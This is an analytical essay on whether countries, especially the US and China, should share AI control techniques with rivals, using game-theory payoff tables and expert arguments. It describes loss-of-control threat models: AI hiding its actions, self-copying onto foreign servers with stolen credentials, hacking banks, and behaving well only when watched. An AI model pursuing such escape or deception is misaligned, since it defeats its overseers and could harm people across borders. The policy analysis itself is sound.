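# Is AI control a shared interest across nations? The arguments for and against sharing safety techniques with rivals

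## What a solution to AI control is and what sharing it would involve

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is how to keep an AI system acting as people intend when it is more capable than they are. Computing pioneers such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about this problem, and it has become pressing as companies build systems that plan and act with little supervision. Most of the leading companies are in the United States or China, which treat each other as rivals in AI. This rivalry raises the political question of whether a country that learned how to control very capable AI would tell its rivals, and whether it should.

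### The control problem and loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case of an AI system learning a goal its developers didn't intend. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, and nothing in its training distinguished that goal from collecting the coin.

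A game agent that misses a coin harms nobody, and the researchers could see the mistake and retrain it. By contrast, in a loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Bengio and colleagues count only cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and they think three conditions would have to be met together. The system would need abilities that let it evade its overseers, such as hiding what it does or copying itself to other machines. It would need a tendency to use those abilities against people's wishes. And somebody would have to deploy it where it could do damage, such as with access to a power grid. A safety technique is any method that makes loss of control less likely or easier to detect, and it can address any of these conditions. For example, a test can reveal a dangerous ability, a training method can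 weaken a bad tendency, and a rule about permissions can keep the system away from the grid.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed the literature and found no common definition of loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it by whether humans can still "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The differences are not obviously between East and West, though. The statement that AI experts signed at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai concerns systems that operate "outside of anyone's control", the same phrase that Bengio and colleagues use.

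Experts also disagree about how likely any of this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will detect problems in time. As of December 2026, no full solution to the control problem exists, so a country could share only partial techniques. It is unclear whether current lines of research will be enough for more capable systems.

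### What could change hands

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that AI developers can be open to different degrees about their science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A single safety technique also has several parts, and a developer could share some of them and withhold others.

A laboratory that found a way to train models not to hide their mistakes could share it with a rival in several forms. At minimum, it could provide a few pages explaining what to reward during training and why that works. The training code would settle many details that those pages leave open. The training data, here examples of honest and dishonest reports, might have cost more to produce than the code. A test suite, a fixed set of tasks that measures how often a model still hides a mistake, would let the rival find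 out whether it has the problem without revealing how to fix it. Chinese institutions already publish tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites one, ForesightSafety Bench, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The laboratory could also hand over the trained model itself. Releasing open weights, which means publishing a model's parameters for anyone to download and run, gives away the safety training along with everything else the model can do.

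The remaining part is tacit knowledge, which engineers cannot fully write down and instead learn from working with each other. For example, they know which settings ruin the training and which good-looking results are false. Bostrom counts the movement of staff and interns among the important ways AI ideas spread, and notes that copying even a freely published idea takes time and effort. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-played AI races, gives several reasons why a state might fail to use openly available safety research. Its people may not be paying attention, may lack the skill, or may have no time left to adapt a method to a system it was not made for.

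That last difficulty could be serious. Bostrom points out that an adequate control method may depend on the particulars of the system, and that some part of it may be impossible to build until the rest of the system exists. A rival would then receive only instructions and would still have to carry them out.

Sharing here means deliberately letting a rival have a technique, and it can happen in several ways. Publication reaches everyone, including parties the publisher would not have chosen, and cannot be undone. Private transfer goes to one recipient and may be conditional or secret. Joint research is the best way to pass on tacit knowledge because engineers work together directly, but this also means it exposes the most. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such collaboration from coordination,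 in which governments endorse a common aim but pursue it separately. Its example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which 27 nations and the EU signed without undertaking any joint work. For collaboration, it cites a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. A commentary published by LawAI, an institute for law and AI, goes much further and proposes a joint US-Chinese laboratory with one base model, a version of it tuned for each country, and a roughly equal split of the computing power to run them.

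### Why the incentives are unclear

Economists call a good "excludable" if its owner can keep others from using it, and "rivalrous" if one person's use leaves less for others. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) applies these terms to AI. A safety technique is excludable, since its owner can keep it secret, but it is not rivalrous, since any number of laboratories can use it. It is harder to keep others from benefiting from the safety it produces. If an uncontrolled system spread from a Chinese data centre to the rest of the world's, Americans would suffer along with everyone else, as would the Chinese if it spread from an American one. To that extent safety is a public good. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accordingly treats the safety of AI systems as an American concern wherever people develop and deploy them.

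Safety can also be a positional good, worth something to its owner only while others lack it. A country that trusts its AI systems can use them in its army and power stations, while a rival that does not trust its own must hold back or take the risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the most competent humans at most mental tasks, could dominate the world. Anyone who holds that belief will see a working control technique as part of what a country needs to win the race.

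Both descriptions can fit the same technique, and a small model shows how much depends on their relative weight. Countries A and B each hold a safety technique that the other lacks, and each chooses whether to share it. A country gains *b* if its rival shares, whether or not it shares its own technique. If it shares, it loses *c*, the value of its lead, but gains *s* because the rival's systems become safer, for a net gain of *s* − *c*. The tables below fix *b* at 3 and *c* at 2, purely for illustration, and vary only *s*. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

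Suppose that accidents mostly stay inside the country where they happen. A safer rival is then worth little, say 1.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A withholds | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A gets one point more by withholding than by sharing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore withhold and get 0, when each could have had 2 by sharing.

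Now suppose that one uncontrolled system anywhere could ruin both countries. Making B's systems safe does A little good while A's own are dangerous, because A's could still cause the disaster. It does A much more good once A's own systems are safe, because B's are then the only remaining danger. So let *s* be 1 if the rival withholds and 3 if the rival shares.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
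| A shares | 4, 4 | −1, 3 |
| A withholds | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now wants to do whatever B does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one where both share and one where neither does. With these numbers, A should share if it thinks B is more likely than not to share.

Finally, let a rival's accident be so harmful that a safer rival is worth 4 in every case.

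| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 5, 5 | 2, 3 |
| A withholds | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

A country is better off sharing, whether or not its rival does. If it shares alone, it gets less than its silent rival (2 against 3), but it would get 0 if both kept silent.

Scholars have not settled which table fits AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) treats races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is an assurance game because the dangers are so great. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts that the political scientist Robert Jervis had already analysed the arming of rival states as both kinds of game in 1978.

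Mutual withholding can also leave both countries better off than sharing. If the rival's technique is worth only 0.5 and a safer rival only 1, two countries that share end up at −0.5 each and would have done better to keep their secrets. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with this structure, but its players choose between safe and unsafe development. In each round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn only 1 each. Over the whole race, two safe players do better than two unsafe ones if the risk of disaster can climb above about 13 per cent.

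Much of the disagreement over sharing is therefore about *s*, which depends on how likely and how far-reaching loss of control is. Experts disagree about both, and two governments may well do so too. If A believes the third table and B the first, A, the more frightened country, shares its technique and gets nothing in return because B withholds. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* accepts that some states will free-ride and concludes that it is still important for somebody to bear the burden.

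The case is simpler when one country holds the whole solution. The rival has nothing to give back, so *b* drops out, and the leader only has to decide whether a safer rival is worth more than the lost lead, which requires no goodwill. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) similarly argues that the United States can have a security interest in safer AI without trusting China or sharing its frontier models.

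### Where the question came from

The question took its present form in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). As summarised in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom considers several projects that are all close to building advanced AI. If the first to finish wins a great prize, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Collaboration would ease that pressure, and Bostrom listed more sharing of safety ideas among its benefits. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, an essay Tomasik published in 2013 and revised until 2016, describes an opposing effect. Rivals who keep their control insights secret also keep their capability insights secret, so secrecy makes the race slower as well as less safe. Tomasik could not tell which effect was larger.

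A small literature of formal race models grew up around the book, and Bostrom returned to the subject in his paper on openness. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it does not lead to too much openness of other kinds. His reason for the proviso was that open science and code could make the race so close that the leader could not pause for safety work without losing its lead. In *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, a set of slides from the same period, Bostrom (2017) recommended openness for now, together with an ability to withhold science and algorithms later.

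Tomasik already named a race between the United States and China as one reasonable possibility. It has since become the standard example because these are the two leading AI powers and because many American politicians and executives speak of a race with China as a fact, as Rendall and colleagues describe. Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt that China is determined to race to superintelligence. American and Chinese researchers also collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Technical safety research is a newer field in China than in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so writers usually ask whether the United States should share its techniques.

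There are three positions on sharing safety techniques with rivals. Some people would share whatever makes a rival's systems safer, because they think a rival's loss of control endangers everyone. Others would withhold the techniques, because they think these also provide capability and strategic advantage that would strengthen a competitor. A third group would judge each technique separately, sharing those that reveal little of military or commercial value and withholding the rest.

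## The case for sharing

The argument for giving a rival a working control method has four premises:

1. An AI system that escapes control in one country can harm all the others.
2. A state without a solution to the control problem may build dangerous systems anyway.
3. Giving that state the solution makes it less likely to lose control of them.
4. The giver gains more from this added safety than it loses by sharing.

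The premises depend on each other. Let *s* again be what a country gains when its rival's systems become safer, and *c* the value of the lead it gives up by sharing. Then *s* = *p* × *f* × *x* × *H*, where *p* is the chance that the rival, left alone, loses control of a system, *f* is the fraction of that chance that the technique removes, *x* is the chance that the damage reaches the country that shares, and *H* is how bad the damage would be. If *p* is 10 per cent, *f* is 40 per cent, *x* is 50 per cent and *H* is 100, then *s* is 2, which just balances a *c* of 2. If the damage would be ten times worse, *s* is 20 and sharing is an easy choice. But if the rival cannot make the technique work, *f* is zero and so is *s*, however bad the damage would be.

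### How an accident in one country could harm another

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, have repeatedly defended the first premise. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell started the meetings in 2023 with Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Four more meetings had followed by 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, says that loss of human control could lead to "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". It does not explain how the harm would spread between countries, but there are several ways it could.

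One risk that crosses borders is self-copying. A trained model is a set of files, so an agent with internet access could obtain passwords, break into servers abroad and run copies of itself there. Switching off the original would not stop the copies, and the operators' government would have no authority over the foreign data centres. The University of Technology Sydney article notes that AI agents can already write and run code, obtain credentials and act on outside systems. It also cites recent incidents in which OpenAI's autonomous systems got past their constraints. Getting past constraints is easier than keeping copies running on other people's servers, but a system would have to do it first.

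An uncontrolled system could also do damage abroad from the country where it runs, for example by breaking into foreign banks or cloud providers to get money or computing power for its task. Because countries run much of the same software, an attack on one can spread to others that were not targets. The Sydney article says this gives both the United States and China an interest in containing AI-enabled cyber incidents early. At the London meeting in April 2026, IDAIS scientists warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill might acquire some of the cyberattack methods that states use, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). That warning is about people misusing AI, but a system that can do this for a criminal could also do it with nobody in charge.

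The third route is mistaken attribution, where a country blames a rival's government for something the rival's AI did on its own. Suppose an uncontrolled Chinese system broke into an American military network during a naval standoff. American officers would trace the intrusion to China and have to decide whether Beijing had ordered it. They would have little reason to believe a Chinese denial, since Beijing would also deny a deliberate attack. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to advise on AI and defence, worried about similar misunderstandings in a January 2021 draft report. It expected AI-enabled weapons to cause unintended escalation when they failed, when they interacted in untested conditions, or when people or machines misread a signal. It also expected AI to speed up warfare, leaving less time to calm a crisis.

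Most AI accidents would probably stay local, though. If a faulty system shut down part of the Chinese power grid, the harm would fall mostly on people in China, and the United States would gain little by preventing it. A supporter of sharing can accept this and reply that accidents that stay local mostly involve systems that somebody can switch off. In a loss of control, nobody can switch the system off, and the abilities that let it evade its operators, such as hiding and copying itself, would also help it spread abroad. This reply is convincing for general-purpose agents with internet access, but less so for a system on a closed network, which could be impossible to remove from one country's grid and still never leave it.

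The reply also holds if only a few accidents harm other countries. If 99 accidents in 100 do no harm abroad and the hundredth does 10,000 units of harm, the average is still 100 units per accident.

Bostrom finds it "quite problematic" to suppose that well-behaved AI systems elsewhere might hold a rogue one in check, which is another possible reason for expecting harm to stay contained. Systems built from the same template could share a flaw, and having many systems does not guarantee that any of them will act in people's interests. He compares this to the position of other hominid species, which gained little from competition among modern humans. He also cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, as an example of how even simple programs can fail together in ways that nobody planned.

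### Why a rival might build a system it cannot control

Bostrom expects dangerous systems mainly because a team in a close race could lose its lead by pausing for safety work (his example is a six-month pause). The more teams are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards. Safety may also reduce performance, and a team whose safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one could lose for that reason alone. The Sydney article describes the same pressure on governments today: Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing fears falling further behind.

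But even a state that cares only about winning would put some effort into safety. *Superintelligence 28* notes that a state that puts no effort into safety may win a worthless world. It would often do better to accept a lower chance of winning a more valuable one. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for a single state.

| Safety effort | Chance of winning the race | Chance of keeping control if it wins | Wins and keeps control | Wins and loses control |
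|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 12% | 48% |
| Some | 50% | 70% | 35% | 15% |
| Full | 30% | 95% | 28.5% | 1.5% |

The state does best for itself by making some effort, but that leaves a 15 per cent chance of a disaster that other countries would share, ten times the chance if it made a full effort. So the second premise only requires a rival that counts its own losses and ignores everyone else's, not a reckless one.

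Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in the same post, doubts that safety and competitiveness conflict this much. Customers may reward careful companies, and AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. If so, rivals will solve more of the safety problem themselves, and sharing techniques with them will prevent less harm.

A state might also build a dangerous system because it wrongly believes the system is safe. Bostrom thinks developers can deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get more objective feedback about capability. Anyone can check whether a model has solved a mathematics problem, but a model that behaves well only when watched looks just like a safe one while people are watching. Bostrom therefore suggests that outside help may benefit safety work more than capability work, which is a reason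 to share tests as well as training methods.

Evidence about how actual rivals behave is thin. NSCAI found little sign that America's competitors tested autonomous weapons as rigorously as the Pentagon did. It cited reports that Russia had sent poorly performing robotic vehicles into combat in Syria. For China, it relied mostly on the absence of published rules, though it acknowledged that secret ones might exist. These findings concerned weapons in 2021, while the most capable AI models of 2026 come from companies under different pressures.

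Chinese leaders have also heard warnings about loss of control. According to aisafetychina's *World AI Conference Recap*, one came from Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI a few months earlier. He was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. A leadership that takes this seriously is less likely to be reckless and more likely to use a control technique if offered one.

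### What a shared technique would change

Jason Matheny, who has headed RAND and served as an NSCAI commissioner, has called for safety technology that "you would want your competitors to use". A country that invents a strategic technology, such as a better missile or a faster chip, usually wants to be the only one to have it. But a country that invents a control technique may be better off if its rival has it too. The rival has its own reasons to keep control of its AI systems, so no inspector has to force it to use the technique.

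In the race above, suppose that another country gives the state a technique that raises its chance of keeping control to 95 per cent without slowing it down. If the state makes the same effort as before, it has a 47.5 per cent chance of winning with its system under control, and its chance of winning and then losing control falls from 15 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Both countries gain, provided that the extra safety does not lead the state to race faster.

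NSCAI proposed something similar for weapons in a draft chapter, which called for government funding of research on features that would stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming an autonomous weapon. The draft added that, if appropriate, these methods "could be shared with Russia and China" to prevent loss of control or the spread of such weapons to others. The final version, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, again urged the government to "double down" on these features. This support is notable because it came from an official American body that otherwise wanted to out-innovate both countries. It is also narrow, since preventing unauthorised use of a weapon would do nothing to make a general-purpose AI system follow its operators' intentions.

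The commission's precedent for sharing was the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States had discussed PALs with the Soviet Union, but the commission was unsure whether AI had an equivalent, a technique that reduces accidental escalation without greatly improving a weapon's military performance. If anyone developed such techniques, the government would have to decide case by case whether to share them.

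Bucknall and colleagues suggest a candidate closer to the control problem, a technique that reliably makes AI systems less likely to copy or improve themselves without human approval. They think a state that found one could share it if this lowered the total risk and revealed no sensitive commercial or security information. Such a technique would directly block the self-copying route, so a foreign government would benefit from it even if it cared nothing about accidents inside the rival's borders.

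Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, has suggested that each country do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. A country could then keep its models and engineers at home and still publish what it learned about controlling the models.

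The IDAIS scientists want more joint work than this. After their first meeting, they called coordinated global action on safety research "critical", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Venice they asked states to treat AI safety as a cooperative area "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". They also proposed international funds for research on safety and verification, including ways for states to check each other's safety claims. The funds would eventually grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. These proposals are for solving the problem together and don't settle what a country should do if it solves the problem alone, although scientists who regard safety as a global public good would presumably not want it to keep the answer secret.

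Wide sharing can also spread a technique's flaws. If every country relied on the same method and it stopped working once AI systems passed some level of capability, they could all lose control of their systems at about the same time.

### What the giver gains and loses

A country can benefit from sharing safety techniques without feeling any goodwill toward its rivals. RAND makes the case in terms of American security, saying the United States may want to "keep its competitors safer to assure its own safety". Arms reductions carry a different risk, because the United States would be worse off if it scrapped missiles while China secretly kept its own. If the United States shares a control technique and China ignores it, the danger from Chinese AI stays the same, and the United States loses only the effort of sharing and what the technique revealed.

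Sharing a safety technique could still reveal something valuable to a rival. RAND accepts that safer Chinese AI is good for the United States but is wary of most ways of helping to achieve it. It warns that such help must not also make Chinese AI more capable, and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and work on risk management protocols or incident reporting instead.

Some supporters extend the argument to states that want to dominate the world. Such a state gains nothing from an uncontrolled AI system, no matter who builds it, because the system could destroy whatever the state hoped to rule. Russell makes a related point about the race in Yicai Global's *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*. He hopes for less of an arms-race mentality and more work on AI that people can control and trust, which he calls "the only technology that has value".

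This is a good reason not to hope that a rival's safety work fails, but a weaker reason to help with it. A state that seeks dominance ranks its own victory first, a world ruined by AI last, and its rival's victory somewhere in between. If it thinks losing would be almost as bad as ruin, it gains little from making the rival's AI controllable. It clearly gains from sharing only if the rival's AI could cause a disaster even though the rival was not going to win, for example by going wrong while the rival is behind. A state that would much rather lose than see everyone ruined has more reason to share.

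Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also makes a moral argument for collaboration. Under his common good principle, people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and to serve widely shared ethical ideals. If countries believed they would share the benefits even after losing the race, they would have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed, and a leader would have less reason to guard its lead. The principle does not mention safety techniques, but a country that meant to share the benefits of superintelligence would have little reason to withhold the means of controlling it.

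Bostrom wanted people to adopt the principle early, while nobody knew who would benefit most from it. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene gives the same reason for a similar principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018). Some person, company or nation will have advanced AI first, and Greene wants everyone to agree "before we know who really has it" that it is not a private good. That uncertainty has shrunk now that the United States and China are clearly ahead, and their governments are less likely to agree to terms that ignore who is winning. A commenter on the reading-group post objected more bluntly that everyone would support the principle until somebody gained an advantage, and then that party would stop sharing.

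Bostrom also argued that compromise might require less sacrifice than it seems, because each addition to a person's wealth is worth less than the one before. If each doubling of wealth is equally valuable, a country that becomes 500 times richer instead of 1,000 times richer gives up only a tenth of the benefit. He acknowledged that returns might diminish less in future, for instance if money could buy a longer life. The argument also does not apply well to military power, which matters to a state mainly relative to that of its rivals.

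A promise to share would also have to be believable. In his later paper on openness, Bostrom noted that a developer who can go back to secrecy at any time has not really committed to sharing. Handing over a safety technique could make such a promise more believable, because the giver cannot take it back. It would still be limited evidence of good faith, since a country could share its safety techniques and intend to keep all the profits and power.

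### Which premises depend on evidence

Researchers can directly study much of the first premise, including whether AI systems can copy themselves across networks and keep running, and whether attacks on shared software spread between countries. Estimates of *H* will remain partly guesswork because researchers cannot measure the damage from a large loss of control before it happens.

Whether a state without a solution to AI control would build dangerous systems depends on how its government and laboratories behave under pressure. Other countries can learn about this from published safety tests, incidents and intelligence, but possibly too late. It is easier to test how much a shared technique helps. A laboratory could give one to engineers who had no part in developing it and measure how much safer their systems became. That experiment would not show whether a government that received the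 technique would then take more risks. The best available evidence on that comes from earlier technology races.

The last premise depends partly on facts, such as how much capability a technique gives away, and partly on how a government weighs losing its lead against risking a catastrophe. Two governments could agree on every estimate of the danger and still disagree about sharing, because only one of them would accept second place.

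## The case against sharing

A country can accept that an uncontrolled AI system anywhere would endanger everyone and still refuse to help a rival control one. Its reasons would mostly concern what the rival might do with AI that works as intended. But the best-known writers on this side argue mainly for keeping a lead in AI, and some of them would still let safety methods spread, either now or once the race has a clear winner.

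### A control technique can release a brake

Armies and companies hold back AI systems they don't trust. A general who thinks autonomous drones might attack their own side will keep them grounded, and the country across the border is safe from them without a treaty. If a foreign laboratory explains how to make the drones reliable, they become safer for their operators, but the general also has a reason to use them, which makes them more dangerous for everyone else.

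Sharing a safety technique could even make loss of control more likely. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discuss fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors. They write that unless states coordinate, a state's decision to start this process depends on its chance of losing control. Suppose a government will go ahead only if it puts that chance at 10 per cent or less, and its current estimate is 30 per cent. A technique that removes three-quarters of the risk lowers it to 7.5 per cent, so the government goes ahead, and the rest of the world faces a 7.5 per cent risk instead of none.

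But a government that started at 8 per cent would have gone ahead anyway, and the same technique cuts its risk to 2 per cent. The argument therefore applies only to a rival that is holding back. The rival's limit also matters, because a technique cannot lead a well-informed government to take a larger risk than it already accepts. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept a chance of three in a million that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more. A rival with Compton's limit would add almost nothing to the world's danger by going ahead, while a rival with the higher limit has little holding it back and may go ahead without anybody's help.

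The brake probably works better in armies than in companies. In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark (2024) observes that military leaders use AI they can control because they do not want to lose control of their technology. Companies seem less cautious. A policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, *2028* (2026), cites a US government test of R1-0528, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, the model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures concern misuse rather than loss of control, but they suggest that poor safety does not stop a company from releasing a model.

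### Control serves whoever holds it

A control technique makes an AI system do what its operators intend, whatever that is. *We're all in this together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an "aligned" system does what its designers wanted, although the word suggests that the system is good for humanity. The designers may want to jail their critics or invade a neighbour.

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, describes how far this could go. The essay is a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a long forecast he wrote after leaving OpenAI. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or join a revolt. A ruler whose robotic forces obeyed perfectly would not have to fear a coup or an uprising, and might never lose power. Aschenbrenner says his worry goes beyond a belief that democracies have better values. He does not know what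 the right values are, so he wants a world that can still correct its mistakes.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state with a very powerful AI threatens its rivals' survival whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. In the case for sharing, every accident prevented in the rival's country counted as a gain. But if each prevented accident leaves the rival with a powerful system that obeys it, and this harms the giver by an amount *D*, the gain from a safer rival becomes *s* = *p* × *f* × (*x* × *H* − *D*). With the earlier figures of 10 per cent, 40 per cent, 50 per cent and 100, *s* is 2 when *D* is zero, 1.2 when *D* is 20 and zero when *D* is 50. When *D* is above 50, *s* is negative, so preventing the accident leaves the giver worse off.

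Out of similar fears, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). This coalition of democracies would build AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to advanced chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting that offer than continuing to compete. Amodei's description of the offer does not mention safety techniques.

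A commenter on Tegmark's post suspected that the whole dispute depends on two probabilities. The commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of permanent authoritarian rule, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50 to 75 per cent, well above the 5 to 25 per cent he gives to disaster from AI itself. People who worry most about loss of control would consider disaster from AI more likely. A difference of this kind would explain why people who agree that AI could escape control still disagree about helping China prevent it.

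One reply is that disobedient AI would not protect anybody from a dictator. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Control Inversion* argues that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". A dictator who built them would then fall along with everyone else. This is a good reply to people who want to win the race with today's methods, but a weaker one to the case against sharing, because a control technique that worked would let the dictator keep the power.

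A better reply is that withholding the technique would prevent less repression than it seems to. Anthropic itself describes how Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, none of which required solving the control problem. The technique would matter for the later step of replacing human enforcers altogether. That would be a far worse loss of freedom, so the argument against sharing still largely holds for the most capable systems.

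The argument that obedient AI is dangerous in the wrong hands also applies to more governments than its supporters usually have in mind. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, accuses Amodei of a "shockingly simplistic" view in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies, and warns about what the American military would do with the same power. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei himself has asked democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Anyone who withholds control techniques from Beijing for this reason should also want strict limits on their use in Washington.

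### A lead gives the leader time to be careful

Aschenbrenner expects that the leading country may need to stop for six months in the middle of automated AI research to make sure that its systems are safe, which would be possible with a two-year lead but not with a two-month lead. Amodei used almost the same numbers in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, saying that a country two years ahead might spend six months of that time on safety. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic estimates that the American lead is several months or more and hopes to extend it to between 12 and 24 months.

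Sharing a safety technique could shorten the lead even if the technique didn't improve capability, because it would save the rival time. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and each country needs nine months to make its next system safe. If the leader shares its method and the rival can adapt it in three months, the rival saves six months and the lead shrinks to two, which is too short for the leader's pause.

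Sharing saves a rival this time only if the rival would have done the safety work itself. A reckless rival would have skipped it, so receiving the techniques does not speed it up, and using them may slow it down. The argument about preserving a lead is therefore most convincing when the rival is careful, but a careful rival was also the least likely to lose control. Sharing with a careless rival puts the leader at little disadvantage and could prevent much more harm.

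If a country wants a lead so that it has time for safety work, then by the time it has a working control method, it has already done some of that work. It might still want a lead to prepare for the next generation of systems. Hendrycks and colleagues think nobody will permanently solve the problem of controlling automated AI research, because the safeguards will have to change as quickly as the systems do.

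Some critics doubt that chasing a lead makes anyone careful. Tegmark expects that if the West races, China will too, and that both will cut corners. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that talk of AI as a struggle for national survival helps create the danger it describes. A long lead could also frighten the country behind. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that might give a rival permanent dominance, starting with spying and hacking and escalating, if necessary, to missile strikes on data centres. Aschenbrenner also sees strong incentives to strike first. A leader that expects an attack on its data centres may not feel it can spare six months for safety work.

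Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* raises a different objection to the argument, calling the effect of AI safety on the race "too small to matter". If caution slows a country that little, the country does not need a long lead to be cautious. But a six-month pause would be a significant delay, and Aschenbrenner and Amodei have such a pause in mind.

Neither of them concludes that America should keep its safety methods to itself permanently. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" while the race is close, since either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer China a guarantee of noninterference and a share of AI's peaceful benefits in exchange for accepting safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. But a rival in a close race is most likely to lose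 control of its AI before anyone has clearly won, and so before this deal would be offered.

Amodei would not wait to share safety techniques. In the ChinaTalk interview, he was sceptical about cooperation with China, although he thought it worth trying, and he wanted stricter export controls on advanced chips. But he also hoped Anthropic's safety methods would spread everywhere. These include interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. "I'd be happy to have DeepSeek copy these methods," he said. His position shows that a person can want a large lead in capability and still want rivals to have the safety techniques. Anthropic's 2026 paper is more guarded. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and says these talks are most likely to succeed while America is far ahead.

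Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small rogue states, but they do not recommend a monopoly for either superpower. They hope the great powers will one day develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision. They do not say whether the powers should give each other safety techniques before then.

A lead may be harder to keep than these plans assume. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares Aschenbrenner's forecasts with later events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected governments to guard AI more and more closely, but they have made commercial deals and loosened export controls.

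### A technique cannot be taken back

Nobody can revoke a shared idea the way they can revoke access to chips. If a Chinese company rents American chips through the internet, the supplier can cut it off at once, as Amodei noted in the same interview. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that would stop working unless their maker regularly renewed permission. Aschenbrenner thinks a laboratory's key algorithms could pass to a rival in a one-hour call, and the core of a control method might be just as quick to explain. The recipient would still have the method after a change of government or the outbreak of war.

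A country may have reason to wait even when sharing looks like a good bet. Suppose sharing a technique benefits the giver by 2 if the technique has no military use but harms it by 6 if it does, and the chance of a military use is 20 per cent. Sharing today is then worth 0.4 on average. If a year of study would show whether the technique has a military use, the giver could wait and share it only if it has none, which is worth 1.6 on average. Waiting is better unless the giver loses more than 1.2 from the delay itself.

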